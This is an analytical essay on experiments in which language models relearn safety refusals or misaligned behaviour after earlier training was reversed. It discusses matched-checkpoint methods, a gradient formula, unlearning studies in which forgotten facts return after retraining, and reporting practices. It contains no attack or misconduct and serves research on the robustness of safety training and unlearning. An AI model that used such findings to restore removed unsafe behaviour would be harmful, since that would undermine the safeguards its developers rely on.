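Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) matched much more than a single score in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. When they then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

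To check whether the matching procedure itself had made the model quicker to learn, Lee and colleagues put a model with random starting weights through the same procedure. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the earlier training on Korean explains the difference. An experiment on arithmetic gave the same result, and in both experiments the pattern held at every learning rate they tried.

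Models with equal outputs can change at different speeds in training because different weights can produce the same outputs. Suppose a model multiplies a set of internal values by its final weights to get its output. If we double the internal values and halve the weights, every output stays the same. But if ordinary gradient descent then trains only the final weights, the output changes four times as fast, because the doubled values double both the size of each weight update and the effect of a given weight change on the output. Yong and colleagues prove that two classifiers can give the same outputs on every example in a dataset and still represent the examples differently.

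A match on the safety rate is much looser than this, since it leaves the models free to give different answers. Here are two imaginary models that choose among four answers:

| Answer | Model with long Stage 1 | Model with short Stage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal taught in Stage 1 | 30% | 10% |
| Another safe answer | 20% | 40% |
| One unsafe answer | 25% | 25% |
| Another unsafe answer | 25% | 25% |

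Both models have a safety rate of 50%, and Stage 3 trains both on the refusal. In the simplest case of the equation that Huang and colleagues derive, the first small update raises the safety rate in proportion to

$$S(1-S)\left[q - S\sum_i a_i^2 + (1-S)\sum_j u_j^2\right].$$

Here $q$ is the refusal's share of the safe answers, $a_i$ is each safe answer's share of the safe answers, and $u_j$ is each unsafe answer's share of the unsafe answers. Huang and colleagues call $q$ the driving force and the rest of the bracket the rebound force. The formula gives 0.148 for the model with the long Stage 1 and 0.028 for the other, so the first starts improving more than five times as fast from the same score.

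Huang and colleagues hypothesize that Stage 1 leaves a difference of this kind. Matching is meant to remove the difference in score and leave the difference in answers, though the remaining difference would be a flaw in an experiment that needed identical models.

The experimenter could also test whether an internal measurement predicts relearning speed. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 models that had unlearned facts about fictional authors. They measured how often they could decode the forgotten names from a model's intermediate computations when its answers did not mention them. This rate varied widely among models with similar behaviour scores.

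In a subset of models that Song and colleagues retrained, those with more internal access recovered in fewer steps (a rank correlation of −0.70). Internal access was less strongly correlated with how much knowledge returned, at 0.35, or 0.33 after controlling for behaviour and general ability. Among models that passed the behavioural test of forgetting, which are the closest to a matched group, that correlation was 0.18. The measure of internal access was no better than chance at predicting which facts would return, and when Song and colleagues trained models to lower it, more knowledge came back after retraining. It is therefore safer to record such a measure at matched checkpoints than to use it to choose them.

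### Does the published inference hold?

Huang and colleagues conclude that matched starting scores ensure that any acceleration in Stage 3 comes from traces of Stage 1. This conclusion holds only if the runs have equal measured scores, equal true scores and equal judge errors, and nothing else about their histories affects speed.

The measured scores were close enough by Huang and colleagues' own standard, since every chosen checkpoint met its tolerance.

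It is less certain that the true scores are equal, because Huang and colleagues' method has no confirmation sample. Averaging over three seeds reduces the standard error of the starting gap between two Stage 1 lengths to about 1.3 points for a safety rate near 50% and 2.7 points for a misalignment rate near 5%.

The agreement between experiments is stronger evidence. If only chance gaps in starting score affected speed, runs with four different Stage 1 lengths would finish in exact order of length in about one experiment in 24. Huang and colleagues found the same trend for safety, misalignment and both directions of sentiment training, and in more than one model. Chance gaps are very unlikely to produce such agreement, but a systematic error could. For example, a longer Stage 1 might slow the score's return to baseline, so that a first-crossing search stops further from the baseline.

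Unequal judge errors are a bigger problem for interpreting the measured score than for measuring how fast it changes. The same judge scores every checkpoint, so a model that starts at the matched score has no head start on that measure. But a model could quickly recover the style of the Stage 1 responses and score well on ShieldGemma before it becomes equally safe by human standards. The sentiment experiments use a different classifier and show the same trend, so a quirk of ShieldGemma cannot explain all the results. A claim about safety itself still needs human labels from Stage 3.

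Training history is a broad explanation for a difference in speed. Huang and colleagues choose the length of Stage 1, so if the starts are truly equal, that choice must cause any consistent difference. However, a longer Stage 1 also gives the model more training overall, and it may change how many Stage 2 steps the model needs to return to baseline. Either could make the model more responsive to any further training, as in the example with doubled internal values.

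Two controls would help separate these explanations. The experimenter could train the matched checkpoints on an unrelated task to see whether a long Stage 1 speeds up that training too. The experimenter could also give another group of models a Stage 1 of the same length, with the same prompts but unrelated responses, much like Zhou's control history.

The matched checkpoints still gave the Stage 1 responses a higher probability than the base model did, which is some direct evidence for a specific trace. Huang and colleagues measured this only in Gemma-2-2B, and the probability rose less regularly with Stage 1 length for misalignment. The evidence would be more convincing if, among runs with the same Stage 1 length, those with the larger trace also relearned faster. Huang and colleagues describe their experiments as "consistency evidence" for the theory, which is fairer than saying that the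 match establishes the cause.

Their results make a good case that longer earlier training speeds up relearning, but they do not establish how large the effect is. The case is weakest for misalignment, where a modest difference in relearning speed could come largely from unequal starting rates. On the S-shaped curve, starting at 10% instead of 5% cuts the time to reach 50% by a quarter, whatever the learning speed, and a single check on 44 prompts often fails to detect that difference in starting rate. Lee and colleagues' language experiment and Zhou's adjusted results make it more plausible that earlier training has a real effect, although neither tested safety training.

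### What to report

A report on matched runs should give readers enough information to judge whether a head start could explain the result:

- **Both rates, with counts.** The counts should distinguish prompts from completions, as in "44 prompts with 21 completions each".
- **The confirmed gap and its interval.** The report should give these both against the baseline and between the runs whose speeds it compares.
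- **The margin and the reason for it.** Dividing the margin by the speed near the start converts it into steps, which readers can compare with the claimed effect.
- **The search rule.** This includes how many checkpoints the experimenter measured, how the rule breaks ties and which candidates failed confirmation.
- **The seeds.** Readers need the starting score and relearning time for every seed, including runs that never reached the target. An average can hide one badly matched run.
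- **Results at a second matching point.** The experimenter could match the runs again at a safety rate of 50% as well as 45%. If a long Stage 1 speeds up relearning from both, one lucky match is a much less likely explanation. The second start also measures the value of a gap directly: if model B needs 90 steps from 45% and 80 from 50%, a five-point lead is worth ten steps.
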